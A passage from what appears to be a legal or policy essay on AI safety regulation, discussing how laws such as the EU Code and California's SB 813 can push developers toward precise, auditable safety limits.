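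A legislature can reduce the incentive to be vague by specifying what a framework must contain. The EU Code partly does this by requiring measurable tiers, and the Commission can challenge a company whose tiers are too loose to apply. A law could also reward precision, as Regulation B did when it let lenders with statistically sound scoring systems use age in ways that other lenders could not. No AI law yet offers a developer similar protection for adopting a fixed safety limit. California's SB 813, signed in 2026, comes closest. It creates a system of state-approved verifiers, and a developer that volunteers for an audit can cite it in court. Moses describes the audit as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability. The state has until May 2027 to set the criteria for approving verifiers.
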